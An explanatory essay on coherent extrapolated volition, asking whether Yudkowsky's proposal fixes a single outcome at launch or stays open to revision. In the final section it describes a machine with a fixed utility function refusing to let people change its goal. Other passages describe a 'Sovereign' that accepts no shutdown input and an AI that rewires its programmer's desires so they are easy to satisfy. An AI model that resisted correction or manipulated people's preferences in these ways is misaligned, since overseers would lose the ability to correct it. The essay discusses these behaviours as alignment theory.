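# Coherent extrapolated volition: a fixed endpoint or an ongoing process?

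## What coherent extrapolated volition is, and what could be fixed in it

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for an AI powerful enough to shape the whole human future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), published it in 2004. The AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It would act only where those idealized wishes agree.

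The proposal grew out of a worry about writing values down directly. Programmers who give a machine a list of moral principles also give it every mistake in the list. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) complains that people who offer such lists never ask what happens if the list is wrong. In a later article on the website Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to promote glorious deaths in battle. A modern list could look as bad a thousand years from now. Under CEV, programmers would instead give the machine a question about people and leave it to work out the answer, an approach that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity.

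It is less clear whether the machine answers that question only once. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, names CEV as a precursor but does not assume that flourishing extrapolates to "a coherent endpoint". The contrast suggests that CEV needs such an endpoint. Yet Yudkowsky describes CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting rule that may write its own replacement. Readers can therefore interpret CEV as either a procedure that stays open to revision or a single outcome that its builders specify when they switch the machine on.

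### Decisions and volitions

Yudkowsky explains what he means by volition with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. Someone who knows where it is and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him.

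That case is easy because the Fred who knows about box B differs from the real Fred by a single fact. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what code Fred would want a friendly AI to run. To answer, Fred would need years of education and answers to moral questions he cannot yet pose, and today's Fred might not recognize the person he became. Yudkowsky grants that the education could go in different ways and that the resulting Freds would probably write different AIs. Some of Fred's present wishes still apply. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

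The rule that leads from the real Fred to his volition is what Yudkowsky calls a *dynamic*. It takes in a model of a person's mind, along with what the AI knows about the world, and returns an estimate of what the person would want. Extrapolation is the working-out itself. Four idealization conditions define which changes the dynamic should imagine:

- *Knew more.* People have the relevant facts that they now lack, as Fred lacks the location of the diamond.
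- *Thought faster.* People have the time and brainpower to find a better plan, such as getting a banana with three ropes and a teddy bear where they had first pictured an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks.
- *Were more the people we wished we were.* Desires that people disown lose their force, so if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but holds that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified at himself once the hatred had faded, his volition spares Steve.
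- *Had grown up farther together.* People develop by living and arguing with one another, where a cruder model might extrapolate each of them alone in a padded cell.

Each of these conditions involves some judgment about what counts as an improvement. Yudkowsky has also changed his wording. On Arbital he supposes that people know everything the AI knows and know themselves perfectly, which sounds more like an endpoint than a direction of change, and he no longer lists growing up together. But the same article also refers to "directions" of extrapolation, so the new wording alone is weak evidence that he means a fixed endpoint.

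Yudkowsky also proposed three rough measures of how an extrapolation can go wrong, and expected to replace them with something more principled. *Spread* is unpredictability. For example, the best possible prediction might be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you were given it but would complain if you weren't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain a volition to your present self. Fred would agree to box B as soon as someone told him about the diamond, so the distance is short. Sparing Steve is at a medium distance, because Fred might need a good deal of education and argument before he saw the point. At a long distance, the volition is incomprehensible to the present self. Yudkowsky's example is remote future selves who probably attach a huge value to cheesecake for reasons that no one now alive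 could follow.

Yudkowsky wanted distance and spread to weaken an instruction much faster than they weaken a warning. The remote cheesecake-lovers give the AI little reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but they do give it reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists. In a correction he left in the text, Yudkowsky made this rule optional because he feared it would make the starting design too hard to replace.

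### Whose wishes, and how much agreement

The *extrapolation base* is the set of people whose minds the dynamic starts from. In 2004 Yudkowsky set it as humanity as it exists at the start, and left it to those people's extrapolated wishes to decide whether to admit others, such as chimpanzees, on a later round. His Arbital article defends the same boundary against wider ones. Animals and the dead are left out, but if living people would care about them after reflection, those people can protect them or bring them in. Infants and members of uncontacted tribes are included because they will live in the resulting future, even though they can't take part in arguments about AI. Yudkowsky argues that people who disagree about nearly everything else could settle on this boundary, without claiming that it is the morally correct one. He and Nate Soares repeat the argument in *Aligned to whom?*, part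 of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence.

A commenter on the Arbital article disagrees that the boundary is so obvious, pointing out that somebody with many children might ask for weight to go to the people who would have existed in future generations. This objection bears on more than fairness, because who counts as "everyone now alive" depends on the date. A person born a year after the start is outside the base unless some feature of the design includes her.

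Yudkowsky defines *coherence* as strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that show little muddle or spread on the matter, with no strong disagreement against them. The number of people who agree is not decisive, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. He is also not predicting that humanity's wishes will converge. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, quotes him as saying that the AI should act only on the coherent parts, and that where extrapolation could settle in several places, it should keep acceptable options open rather than choose among them. On Arbital, he gives the example that nearly everyone, however far extrapolated, would want not to become paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. People would still differ over pizza toppings,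 so the AI should not interfere with those. If humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the 2004 design calls for the attempt to fail "visibly and safely".

### A target for a later machine

In 2004 Yudkowsky presented CEV as his plan if he and his colleagues first solved the harder technical problems, but he later gave that plan up. The Arbital article describes CEV as something a project might agree on for its *second* advanced AI, once its members were extremely confident that they could align a system with a complicated target. The first should be a Task AGI, which carries out limited jobs. CEV would make a poor first attempt because it gives the machine an open-ended goal to pursue without supervision, because the goal refers back to itself, and because even "know more" is hard to define. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, Yudkowsky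 writes that CEV is "far out of reach" for a first try. He and Soares now call the whole topic a distraction while nobody can put any particular goal into an AI.

In the same 2022 list, Yudkowsky describes a finished CEV machine as a "Sovereign", safe to run even though it accepts no human input trying to stop it. The 2004 text is similar. The programmers may switch the machine off before its final start, but they may not steer it. Yudkowsky thinks they must eventually start it irrevocably and have no further special role. After that, nobody can correct the system from outside, so any later revision has to come through its design.

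### Base, rule and result

Three things in the design could stay fixed or change. Write B for the extrapolation base, E for the rule that extrapolates it, and O for what the system acts on. On the first run,

O = E(B).

If B and E never change, there is a strong case that O never changes either. A companion article on LessWrong treats extrapolated volition as a theory of what "right" means. It identifies what is right, for one person at one moment, with a logical constant, namely the result of running the extrapolation on that person. This result is fixed even before anyone knows it, like the sum of two long numbers that nobody has added yet. The machine's estimate of it may improve, as physicists' estimates of the electron's mass did, but the target stays the same, so such corrections do not count here as changes in O.

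This does not immediately settle the question, for two reasons. First, Yudkowsky expects the machine to extrapolate a range of possibilities because of spread, and he allows that no definite answer may exist even in principle, so O may be a set of measures acceptable across the range. Second, O may include an instruction to leave some matter to people who do not yet exist. The world could therefore change a great deal while O stays the same.

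Asking of B, E and O whether each can change after the start gives four designs.

| Design | Base (B) | Rule (E) | What the system acts on (O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time specification | People alive at the start | The programmers' rule, kept | The first result, kept |
| Chosen successor | People alive at the start, unless the successor admits others | The programmers' rule, then whatever rule its output selects | Whatever the successor returns |
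| Rerun extrapolation | People alive at each run | The programmers' rule, kept | The latest result |
| Open rule and open base | People alive at each run, or whomever the current rule admits | Any rule that an earlier run has selected | The latest result under the latest rule |

Suppose a society has not yet decided whether to allow radical life extension, such as treatments that would let people live for five hundred years. (Yudkowsky gives ageing as an example of a "background rule" of human life, and one he would gladly see reversed.) Some people oppose the treatments because they expect centuries of frailty, and others because they think each generation ought to make way for the next.

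Under a one-time specification, the machine extrapolates people's wishes only once. The expectation of frailty is a factual belief, so if it is false, it disappears when people know more. The conviction about generations may survive. If the extrapolated wishes agree that the treatments should be permitted, the system ensures that they are. If people born two centuries later change their minds, that counts only as far as the first result provided for it. If the extrapolated wishes do not agree, the system leaves the treatments alone, as it would pizza toppings, and the society can argue for as long as it likes. Even then, the question stays open because of the first generation's extrapolated wishes. The LessWrong entry supports this reading of CEV by describing an initial dynamic that generates the AI's utility function, the ranking of outcomes that the AI then pursues.

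If the first run chooses a successor, it returns a new rule and need not settle the question of life extension. The new rule could be a better method of extrapolation, or it could replace extrapolation with something else. Yudkowsky's candidates include a legislative procedure and a constitution. The new rule then settles the life extension question, and may give an answer that the programmers' rule would never have given. But only people alive at the start had any part in choosing the new rule.

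Rerun extrapolation would repeat the question in, say, 2150, with the people alive then. If the first run had permitted the treatments, many of those people might be 150 years old and glad of it. If it had forbidden them, nobody would be that old, and the second run would start from a different population with different experience. Either way, a new result can replace the old one, but the programmers' original definition of "knowing more" stays the same.

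When both the rule and the base can change, the process extrapolates the wishes of the people of 2150 using a rule that earlier runs may have changed, perhaps to give some weight to the unborn, who have less room if people live to five hundred. None of the programmers' choices has to survive, including any protection they built in for the people of their own time.

### Three things that people call a process

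Calling CEV "a process" does not pick out one of these designs, because the word can refer to events in quite different places.

The process of extrapolation can be a computation inside the machine. Yudkowsky describes an idealized version of giving a person new knowledge, having her think for a year, and seeing what she believes after fifty years of growing up. He also allows the machine to ask the improved person for a better definition of wisdom, apply it, and ask again until the answers stop changing. Simulating decades may take only minutes of real time. The machine can finish all of this before it acts, so a one-time specification can include as much simulated reflection as any other design.

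An institution set up by the output is also a process, and it runs in real time. A legislature created by the first run could forbid life extension in one century and permit it in the next. Yudkowsky expected something like this to happen gradually, with direct voting taking over once people had become wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. The design determines whether such a legislature could also amend the arrangement that created it.

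The people themselves go on arguing, having children and changing their minds whatever the machine has computed. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", and he thought people should invent their own philosophies without consulting their extrapolated selves.

The 2004 text allows for all of these, so a defender of the open reading can quote plenty of passages about growth and revision. But the fifty imagined years of growing up show only that a lot of reflection goes into O. To show that CEV stays open after the start, a defender has to identify some way a real century of argument about life extension could change B, E or O.

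## The 2004 proposal as a procedure that can replace itself

The best evidence that CEV can change after it starts is a short passage in which Yudkowsky tells the programmers that they should try to get their rule exactly right but don't need to. They can be wrong about a good deal because the rule's main purpose is to find out what people would want in its place. He calls the step in which the machine rewrites or replaces its own rule *renormalization*.

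### Renormalization, step by step

The programmers begin with their own rule, which we can call E0. It has to be definite enough for engineers to build and work well enough to answer very complicated questions about what people would want. The programmers can tinker with it for years, and the machine may make some obvious improvements before attempting anything larger.

E0 first has to settle which parts of a person count towards their volition. Fred may have desires that he would not want anyone to act on, even for his sake. So E0 checks whether Fred wants a particular desire included in his volition before it works out what kind of AI his volition favours.

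The next question is about the rule itself, and Yudkowsky words it in three ways. The narrowest version is which dynamic for extrapolating a volition people would want. A broader version is what the code of a friendly AI should look like. The broadest is a request to "write a piece of code that humanity wants to run". The wording matters because a machine that could answer only the narrowest question would always produce another extrapolator, whereas the answer to the broadest may have nothing to do with extrapolation or AI.

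Keeping B for the extrapolation base, we can write the step as

E1 = E0(B, "What should run in place of E0?").

The machine then runs E1. If E1 is a rule for asking the same question again, there can be an E2, and Yudkowsky writes of a "next round of renormalization". If E1 is a constitution, further change has to come through any amendments it allows.

Suppose E0 gives equal weight to all wishes about life extension, whether they concern a person's own ageing or her neighbour's. Extrapolated people might agree that wishes about one's own body should count for more. E1 would then use the new weighting, although no programmer had thought of it. Or they might agree that no machine should weigh wishes at all, in which case E1 could be an assembly that takes ordinary votes.

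E1 could even be nothing. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that learns to predict people successfully, predicts that they would not want to be predicted by a machine without an immortal soul, and so shuts down. He sees no need for a special clause, since shutting down is one of the things people might turn out to want. The same mechanism is supposed to work ahead of time, so that if people would predictably be horrified later, the machine changes the rules now.

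Yudkowsky compares this to an AI that is just clever enough to improve its own code and becomes far cleverer by doing so. But if E0 is badly wrong about what people want, it will probably also be wrong about which rule they want, and nothing outside the machine will correct it. Renormalization can therefore repair only the mistakes in E0 that E0 is good enough to detect. Yudkowsky accepts something close to this, writing that the first rule has to be satisfactory before it can find a better one. He adds that the programmers' choice of first rule may have a huge effect on the human future, since different satisfactory rules could lead to different final ones.

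### An initial dynamic and a Nice Place to Live

The 2004 essay discusses CEV in two roles. As an initial dynamic, CEV is a way of asking which arrangement people want. It could also be the arrangement itself, a lasting system that people live under, which Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live". He thought CEV would do reasonably well in the second role if given some extra rules, or auxiliary dynamics. For example, the machine should choose a small set of background rules for the world and leave the details of individual lives alone. People should be able to understand those rules and learn all of them in a reasonable time.

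He liked these extra rules but kept them out of the initial dynamic, partly for practical reasons. Each addition is one more thing to build and one more guess that could be wrong. The additions also matter only if people choose to live inside humanity's volition "rather than somewhere else", and in that case a decent first rule should be able to work them out for itself, which he lists as a design requirement. The reason that matters most for the procedural reading is that once programmers have built such rules into the structure, removing them in a later round tends to be harder than adding them would have been.

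His fullest example is a proposal to drop the collective part and fulfill each person's extrapolated volition separately. Yudkowsky thinks this might make sense as the final arrangement, which a collective procedure could later adopt, but he rejects it as the first one. If the machine extrapolated each person's volition separately, people could not jointly rewrite the rules for how they affect one another, so the programmers' first attempt at those rules would stand forever.

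A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human. A rule that acted on each person's volition separately, and took the infant's literally, could therefore turn the infant into something else, and the parents would have no way to object. Yudkowsky is appalled by this, but he allows that a later civilization might see nothing wrong with it. His complaint is that the programmers would have decided the matter for everyone just by choosing a rule that treats each person separately.

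Yudkowsky admits that if libertarians are right that nobody should have power over others without their consent, then he is wrong to build a collective rule, because it allows coercion for as long as the majority does. He prefers it only because people can get out of it, but whether they do also depends on the majority. He grants that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent group and 20% another, the 80% might vote to disenfranchise the rest, and he refuses to rule this out in the first rule. Replaceability therefore protects people much better against the programmers' mistakes than against a bad, irreversible step by the first majority. He even guesses that the first replacement will contain a permanent bill of rights.

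The distinction between the two roles also clears up the common misconception that Yudkowsky disowned CEV. According to an old wiki entry on CEV, he "considered CEV obsolete almost immediately after its publication in 2004". The sentence later moved to LessWrong's entry, where it now appears only in the revision history, but people still repeat the claim.

He called the essay obsolete. Two days after writing it, he noticed that he had been conflating the two purposes, and he added an excited note to the text saying so. The note also changes the design by making his rules about coherence optional, because he now counted them among the auxiliary dynamics of a Nice Place to Live. His example of what could go wrong is compromise. If every change requires a compromise, then a proposal to stop requiring compromise needs one too, and people may never get rid of the requirement. He would accept compromise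 over ordinary rules but not over the rules for making rules, where a strong enough agreement should be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely.

So the supposed disavowal made CEV more of a procedure than it had been two days earlier. Yudkowsky ends the same note by remarking that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005, but he didn't. In his later Arbital article, he still defends CEV and describes the software that a CEV machine would run on as lasting "at least until the first time the CEV agent rewrites itself".

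### How much of the future stays open

A first rule that can replace itself might do so only once, within an hour of the start, and leave later people nothing to decide. The procedural reading therefore also relies on passages about the following years. Some of these passages are part of the definition of CEV, and others are only Yudkowsky's guesses about what CEV would produce.

In his definition, Yudkowsky wants the machine to "leave options open, waiting for our decision" where the course of humankind is unpredictable. He adds that people's coherent extrapolated volition may change as they grow up further and make more decisions. This is about as close as he comes in the essay to saying that the target itself moves. For example, if the machine cannot predict whether people will come to accept five-hundred-year lives, it neither supplies nor blocks the life-extension treatments. People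 then settle, through a century of real argument, a question that the machine's computation had left open.

The passage leaves out how the machine would respond to the decision, and its wording fits two possibilities. The machine might read people's minds again and compute a new result, or it might not interfere while people change the world as they have decided, in which case its instructions would stay the same.

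The switch to direct voting is better evidence, because Yudkowsky explains how it would come about. A person's immediate decision always carries some weight in her extrapolated volition, but her volition overrides it when her future self would predictably "shriek in horror" at it. He thinks direct voting is a bad idea now because people's decisions so often conflict with their volitions. As people learn more and grow wiser, their decisions move closer to their volitions, until asking them gives the same answer as extrapolating their volitions.

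In the life extension example, a majority might at first vote to ban the treatments because they expect centuries of frailty. If that expectation is false, the machine gives the vote little weight. Eighty years later, people have seen healthy 150-year-olds and vote knowing the facts. Their vote now agrees with their volition, so the vote can decide. Yudkowsky insists that nobody has to add this handover to the design, because it follows from the way the rule already treats decisions. If that is right, the machine has to keep checking what living people decide long after the start. A gradual handover would be hard to achieve with a machine that read everyone's mind only once, unless that reading had predicted when people would be ready.

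Other passages are weaker evidence than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky would like CEV to serve as a Nice Place to Live, though "not forever", and elsewhere he doubts that humankind will always use it. He guesses that people want the machine to give civilization emergency first aid and leave the rest of humanity's work to humanity. On that guess, the machine would look for measures that are good enough across the whole range of things people might come to want, rather than for the single best future. Rough predictions could be enough. In his example, the machine is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to some proposition under a perfect extrapolation. That might be enough to write the successor rule and to make life decent until direct voting becomes possible.

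These statements describe what people would probably choose, and the first rule doesn't guarantee any of them. If extrapolated humanity wanted the machine to plan everything for the next million years, the initial dynamic would let it. But Yudkowsky does give a reason to expect restraint, which is that he denies CEV any moral authority. He says he would have no obligation to change his opinions if the machine disagreed with him, since he needs to make his own decisions to grow up and vote. He also thinks a CEV that argued with people or showed them its reasoning would probably hurt them.

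### What humanity would decide

None of this would help much if the machine worked out humanity's goals once and then pursued them as its own. Soon after the essay appeared, Michael Roy Ames described the proposal in roughly that way on the SL4 mailing list. He found it confusing that Yudkowsky wrote of "collective volition", an early name for CEV, as *doing* things. Ames took it to be data that the AI would use to figure out what people want, before figuring out how to get it for them.

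In a reply of 12 June, *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*, Yudkowsky (2004) agreed that his wording was confusing but rejected the picture of the volition as an outside thing that a separate AI tries to satisfy. He said the AI treats its own decision process as an approximation to what extrapolated humankind would decide. He denied that it has a constant utility function (a fixed ranking of outcomes) directing it to follow those decisions.

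Someone who holds power of attorney for an elderly woman could aim to satisfy her, or he could try in each case to do what she would do if she were handling the matter herself. If he aims to satisfy her, he can succeed by talking her into wanting less. Yudkowsky worries that a machine whose fixed goal is to satisfy human utility functions could similarly alter people so that they are easy to satisfy.

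He also says that asking what people would *want* is a special case of asking what they would *decide*. Suppose Anna is looking for a flat and will take the first one she rates at 6 or more out of 10. She sees flats rated 5, then 7, then 9, and takes the 7. In the opposite order, she would have taken the 9. The flats are the same in both cases, so no ranking of them can produce both choices. A machine that acts on what Anna wants will keep searching until it gets her the 9, because she likes that flat best, while one that acts on what she would decide will stop at the 7, as she does.

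Including the hours Anna spends on viewings sometimes makes the ranking work. Yudkowsky points out that a utility function can always summarize decisions that obey certain consistency axioms, and that the original mathematics deduces wants from decisions. But people's decisions often break the axioms. People also have to decide how to choose, for instance whether to look for the best option or a good enough one, which Yudkowsky gives as an example of a human choice that is hard to put in terms of expected utility. This choice matters for CEV because of his guess about first aid. Building a machine to maximize a ranking settles the choice in favor of looking for the best option, whatever people would have said about it.

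The same goes for replacing the machine. In the essay, Yudkowsky recalls realizing early on that a self-modifying AI with a constant utility function would not let anyone tamper with that function, so he needed some kind of correctable one. According to the June post, the AI uses the same function to make decisions about its code as it uses for its other decisions. If extrapolated humanity would decide to run something else, the AI has no older goal that would prevent the change.

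This contradicts the encyclopedia's version, in which the initial dynamic generates a utility function for the AI to pursue. It also contradicts the reading of an early critic, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard understood the plan as precomputing a "final" collective volition and then giving it to a superintelligence as its value. He preferred an ongoing interaction between the machine and humanity. The June post is a better guide to what Yudkowsky meant on this point, because he wrote it himself in answer to almost exactly this question.

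However, Yudkowsky says in the post that he isn't sure how to formally define the step from a human decision process to the machine's, so he is describing an intention more than a design. He also never says *which* humankind the machine approximates in later years, so the post leaves open whether B can change.

### Off switches, steering wheels and the Last Judge

Replacement has to start from something, and the essay fixes the programmers' first rule, the population alive at the time, and an irrevocable start.

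Yudkowsky's rule for what the programmers may do before that start is "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He regards tinkering with a running CEV as a way of taking over the world, but thinks anyone may refuse to take part in something. To test his own choices, he asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were writing a superintelligence and honestly feared getting it wrong. Neither side would want the other to write its own principles into the superintelligence, so the best advice each could give is to extrapolate everyone's volition and leave the result alone.

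But the machine might work as designed and still do something terrible. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considers appointing a *Last Judge*, one person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the predicted outcome before the final start and answers only 1 to go ahead or 0 to stop. A judge who could also send back comments would be helping to design the future. On Arbital he suggests putting the volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn only that the answer was no. He also warns there that looking may itself be dangerous, because a simulated future could contain things that damage the viewer's mind.

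Even a Last Judge who returns only one bit gives people today a veto over the future, which makes Yudkowsky uneasy. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led there. He is certain that something in any good future will horrify people today. The Last Judge therefore has to tell whether an outcome is shocking because of moral progress or because the machine is broken, which people in 1800 would have found very hard. Doing without a judge is also risky. In Yudkowsky's example on Arbital, ancient Greeks refuse on principle to look at their result, and an unforeseen flaw causes the machine to turn their world into paperclips.

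In 2004 Yudkowsky left it open whether a Last Judge would be necessary. His general safety rule was to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you do. Under this rule, the programmers would have to verify that the AI was significantly better than they were at checking whether such an AI works sensibly. He hoped that a finished theory of friendly AI would specify how much checking is enough.

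Repeated use of the off switch can let the programmers steer the result. If the judge says no, they may try another definition of volition, and each new attempt gives them a little more choice over the outcome. Yudkowsky would allow about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence (log2 3 is roughly 1.58). A team that tried sixteen versions to find one it liked would have 4 bits of influence, and he calls that sort of thing gerrymandering.

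Some of his fallbacks still come close to letting the programmers steer the outcome. In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested that, after a refusal, the programmers could extrapolate an idealized generic human with an initial push toward altruism, or an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. On Arbital he proposed a check in which the machine also extrapolates the people who contributed to the project and lets them vote yes or no on humanity's result. If they vote no, the machine tries again, leaving out the extrapolated people who would not care about anyone else's wishes or welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors reject the second result too, the machine shuts down. The contributors can't edit either result, but in both proposals the programmers choose what kind of people the second attempt will extrapolate.

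The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought a yes-or-no verdict was too crude. In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, Goertzel (2005) supposes the machine finds that people end up in several quite different camps, depending on the surroundings it assumes they grow up in. The Last Judge could call everything off, or might prefer to divide the universe among the camps. Dividing it would take much more than one bit of information and, as Goertzel concedes, might be something no camp wants. He would rather have the human race study the result together before anyone extrapolates again.

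A Last Judge also needs an outcome to examine. Yudkowsky writes of someone who would "peek at the extrapolated final outcome", and Hibbard complained that the proposal assumes a final state of human history. Yudkowsky's other uses of "final" are less open to this complaint, since there he means a rule that has stopped changing, under which people could go on making history for as long as they liked. But a judge who saw only such a rule, and not what people would later do under it, could hardly tell whether it would end in disaster. For the judge to be useful, the machine has to predict a good part of the future.

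## The argument that it specifies one outcome after all

A Last Judge can look at the result of CEV before the final start only if there is a result to look at. That suggests that the start settles more than Yudkowsky's talk of rewriting and replacement implies. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The programmers fix the rule and the extrapolation base at the start.
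2. The rule and the base together determine the output.
3. The system acts on that output and not on what people later say.
4. So starting the system specifies an outcome, though nobody yet knows which.

Hibbard's complaint about a precomputed final volition comes close to this argument. The argument doesn't require anyone to know the outcome, because a fact can be true before anyone discovers it. For example, the millionth decimal digit of pi was already 1 before anyone computed it in 1973.

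### Rightness as a logical constant

Yudkowsky's moral philosophy supports the first two premises. If what is right for a speaker at a given time is a logical constant, as he claims on Arbital, then her extrapolated volition is as fixed as a digit of pi, whatever anyone thinks of it.

The companion article on LessWrong explains the idea with six apples on a table. The number six comes from applying a function, counting, to what is on the table, not from a label on the apples. The article likewise treats rightness as the result of a function, but a vastly more complicated one that starts from everything a person now values and includes the arguments that could change her mind.

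According to the article, if you took a pill that made you want to kill people, murder would not become right for your new self. Your new self would just want to do something other than what is right, because "right" would still refer to the extrapolation of the mind you actually have. A philosopher would call the word rigid, since it keeps its reference even when you use it to talk about a situation in which your mind is different.

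In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky explains why he wants this rigidity. He compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first works out what 2 + 3 is. The second works out what it will itself display when someone presses those keys, so whatever it displays is correct. Yudkowsky thinks people are like the first calculator, but that an AI told to "do what I want" would be like the second. It could succeed by altering its programmer to crave something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supplying a great many of them. As a simple patch, a commenter suggests defining human values by things that happened before the AI started running. Fixing the base at the start would then be a safety measure.

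In the same comment thread, the philosopher Toby Ord asks whether "should" means something different after a person's preferences change, or whether she was wrong at one of the two times. Yudkowsky replies that the question a person starts from already specifies how it may change. Ord's example is Mary, who cares only about her own pleasure, although certain arguments would bring her to care about everyone's. Yudkowsky counts her openness to those arguments as part of her starting question, so her extrapolated volition may well be to maximize everyone's pleasure, even if she never hears them. But if a hostile AI rewired her brain, it would have harmed her, and something other than "should" would then direct her actions.

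This seems to leave later people with nothing to contribute. Suppose most people oppose life extension at the start, but most favour it by 2150. If new facts and good arguments changed their minds, a proper extrapolation at the start would already have included the change. If a drug or a propaganda campaign changed their minds, the machine has no reason to act on the change.

But that reasoning assumes that good arguments can lead each starting mind to only one set of values, and Yudkowsky doesn't assume this. He writes in the same thread that a person might end up with different values after hearing things in a different order. If so, a real century of argument could settle something that the starting minds did not determine.

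A simpler problem is that most of the people alive in 2150 will be new people, not changed versions of those alive at the start. The logical constant belongs to one speaker at one moment, so a woman born in 2120 has her own, which nobody can derive from the definition of her great-grandmother's. The theory defines what each of them means by "right" but doesn't specify which of them the machine should serve. Yudkowsky's reasons for choosing the people alive at the start are mostly political, and he could choose a different base without changing his theory of rightness. He even writes on Arbital that we should allow for any foreseeable change in what our descendants want, however remote they are from us.

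### What the start determines

Taken literally, the first premise is false, because the programmers' rule can replace itself. But if the same people are consulted in every round of replacement, E0 and B determine E1, E1 and B determine E2, and every later rule also follows from E0 and B. Similarly, a chess program that plays against itself and makes no random choices will play the same game every time. So self-replacement can't defeat the argument unless something new comes in after the start, such as the minds of people born later or a decision that nobody could have predicted.

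The first requirement on Yudkowsky's 2004 list for a friendly AI is to maintain "a well-specified abstract invariant" in a goal system that modifies itself. He lists building a self-modifying system with no invariant target among the easy ways to wipe out the human species. The invariant need not be a particular future, and could be as loose as running whatever humanity would decide to run. But requiring any invariant is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything about CEV can be revised.

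Any alternative to CEV would have to fix something too. *Could Anything Be Right?*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, considers a "ghost of perfect emptiness" that knows nothing of morality and hopes to begin by thinking about it. The ghost can't begin, because thinking means running some specific computation and it has none to run. A constitutional convention likewise has to start with particular delegates and some way of counting their votes. So the first premise, suitably weakened, is true of every possible design, and critics can't hold it against CEV in particular.

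The second premise also has gaps. The rule and the base don't quite determine the output, because the program also needs random seeds, the starting numbers for any random choices it makes. Yudkowsky jokes that he will get them by rolling thirteen six-sided dice, which can land in about 13 billion ways.

A more awkward gap comes from the machine's own influence. The 2004 design looks ahead to find out whether people today threaten things that people in the future will value, but the future depends on what the machine does. If F(O) is the machine's forecast of the world in which it acts on O, then it needs an output for which

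O = E(B, F(O)).

An equation like this can have one solution, several or none. Suppose the machine predicts that permitting life extension would lead to contented 150-year-olds who would be horrified by a ban. It also predicts that forbidding the treatments would lead to a society that has built its customs around the turnover of generations and would be horrified by permission. The people living under each policy would approve of it, so both are solutions. Yudkowsky wrote that he was "still pondering the order-of-evaluation problem" that this raises. The programmers could add a tie-breaking rule, but then their choice of rule would determine the outcome.

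So the comparison with pi is too strong. The output is more like a winning lottery number, which nobody could have worked out in advance but which is settled once the balls are drawn. The second premise therefore holds in a weaker form. By the end of the first run, the starting point has produced some output, even if luck played a part and the output is only a list of acceptable options.

### What a settled goal protects

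The third premise, that the system ignores what people later say, depends on the kind of output. If the output is a utility function, as in LessWrong's encyclopedia entry, the premise seems to hold, because a machine with a fixed utility function has a reason to stop people from changing it.

Suppose the first run produces a function that gives 100 points to a world without life extension and 40 to a world with it. In 2150, nearly everyone asks the machine to swap the two scores. The machine uses its current function to decide whether to accept. If it accepts, its altered self will introduce the treatments, an outcome the current function scores at 40. If it refuses, the outcome scores 100. It therefore refuses, even though it understands the request. In his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would mostly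 reason this way.

Now suppose the original function also takes off 70 points if the machine overrules a nearly unanimous public. Refusing is then worth only 30, so the machine gives way. It would also resist attempts to remove that penalty. A machine with a settled goal protects everything in that goal, which can include attention to what people later say. The third premise therefore follows from the encyclopedia's account only with a further assumption about what the first run puts into the function.

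Giving an AI's goal some protection against later changes in opinion is attractive. A commenter on the 2008 post imagines that someone reprograms all of humanity to enjoy murder, both as killers and as victims. The commenter asks whether an AI should still follow people's earlier preferences or recalibrate and perhaps create more people to be murdered. The commenter also asks whether a CEV machine sets its goal once or keeps adjusting it, and can't find the answer in the 2004 essay. Another commenter replies that the machine would judge the situation by its previous morality, which might or might not require it to reverse the reprogramming.

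Bostrom's account of CEV differs from the encyclopedia's. In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he worries that an AI built around our present moral convictions would leave no room for moral growth. He argues that CEV allows it because the AI tries to do what we would have wished if we had developed further under favourable conditions, and perhaps lost some of our present moral defects. He describes CEV as a process that runs once and then replaces itself with whatever extrapolated humanity wishes for. That might be a paternalistic AI, or a democratic world government that the machine could help to establish before keeping out of sight.

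This account doesn't support reading continuing moral growth into CEV itself. Bostrom describes growth that we *would have* undergone, so it happens in the machine's model of us, and his process runs only once. But he leaves the third premise open. It may well be true if the successor is a paternalistic AI. If the successor is instead a world government, people in 2150 can vote on life extension, and there may no longer be a machine with a utility function to oppose them.

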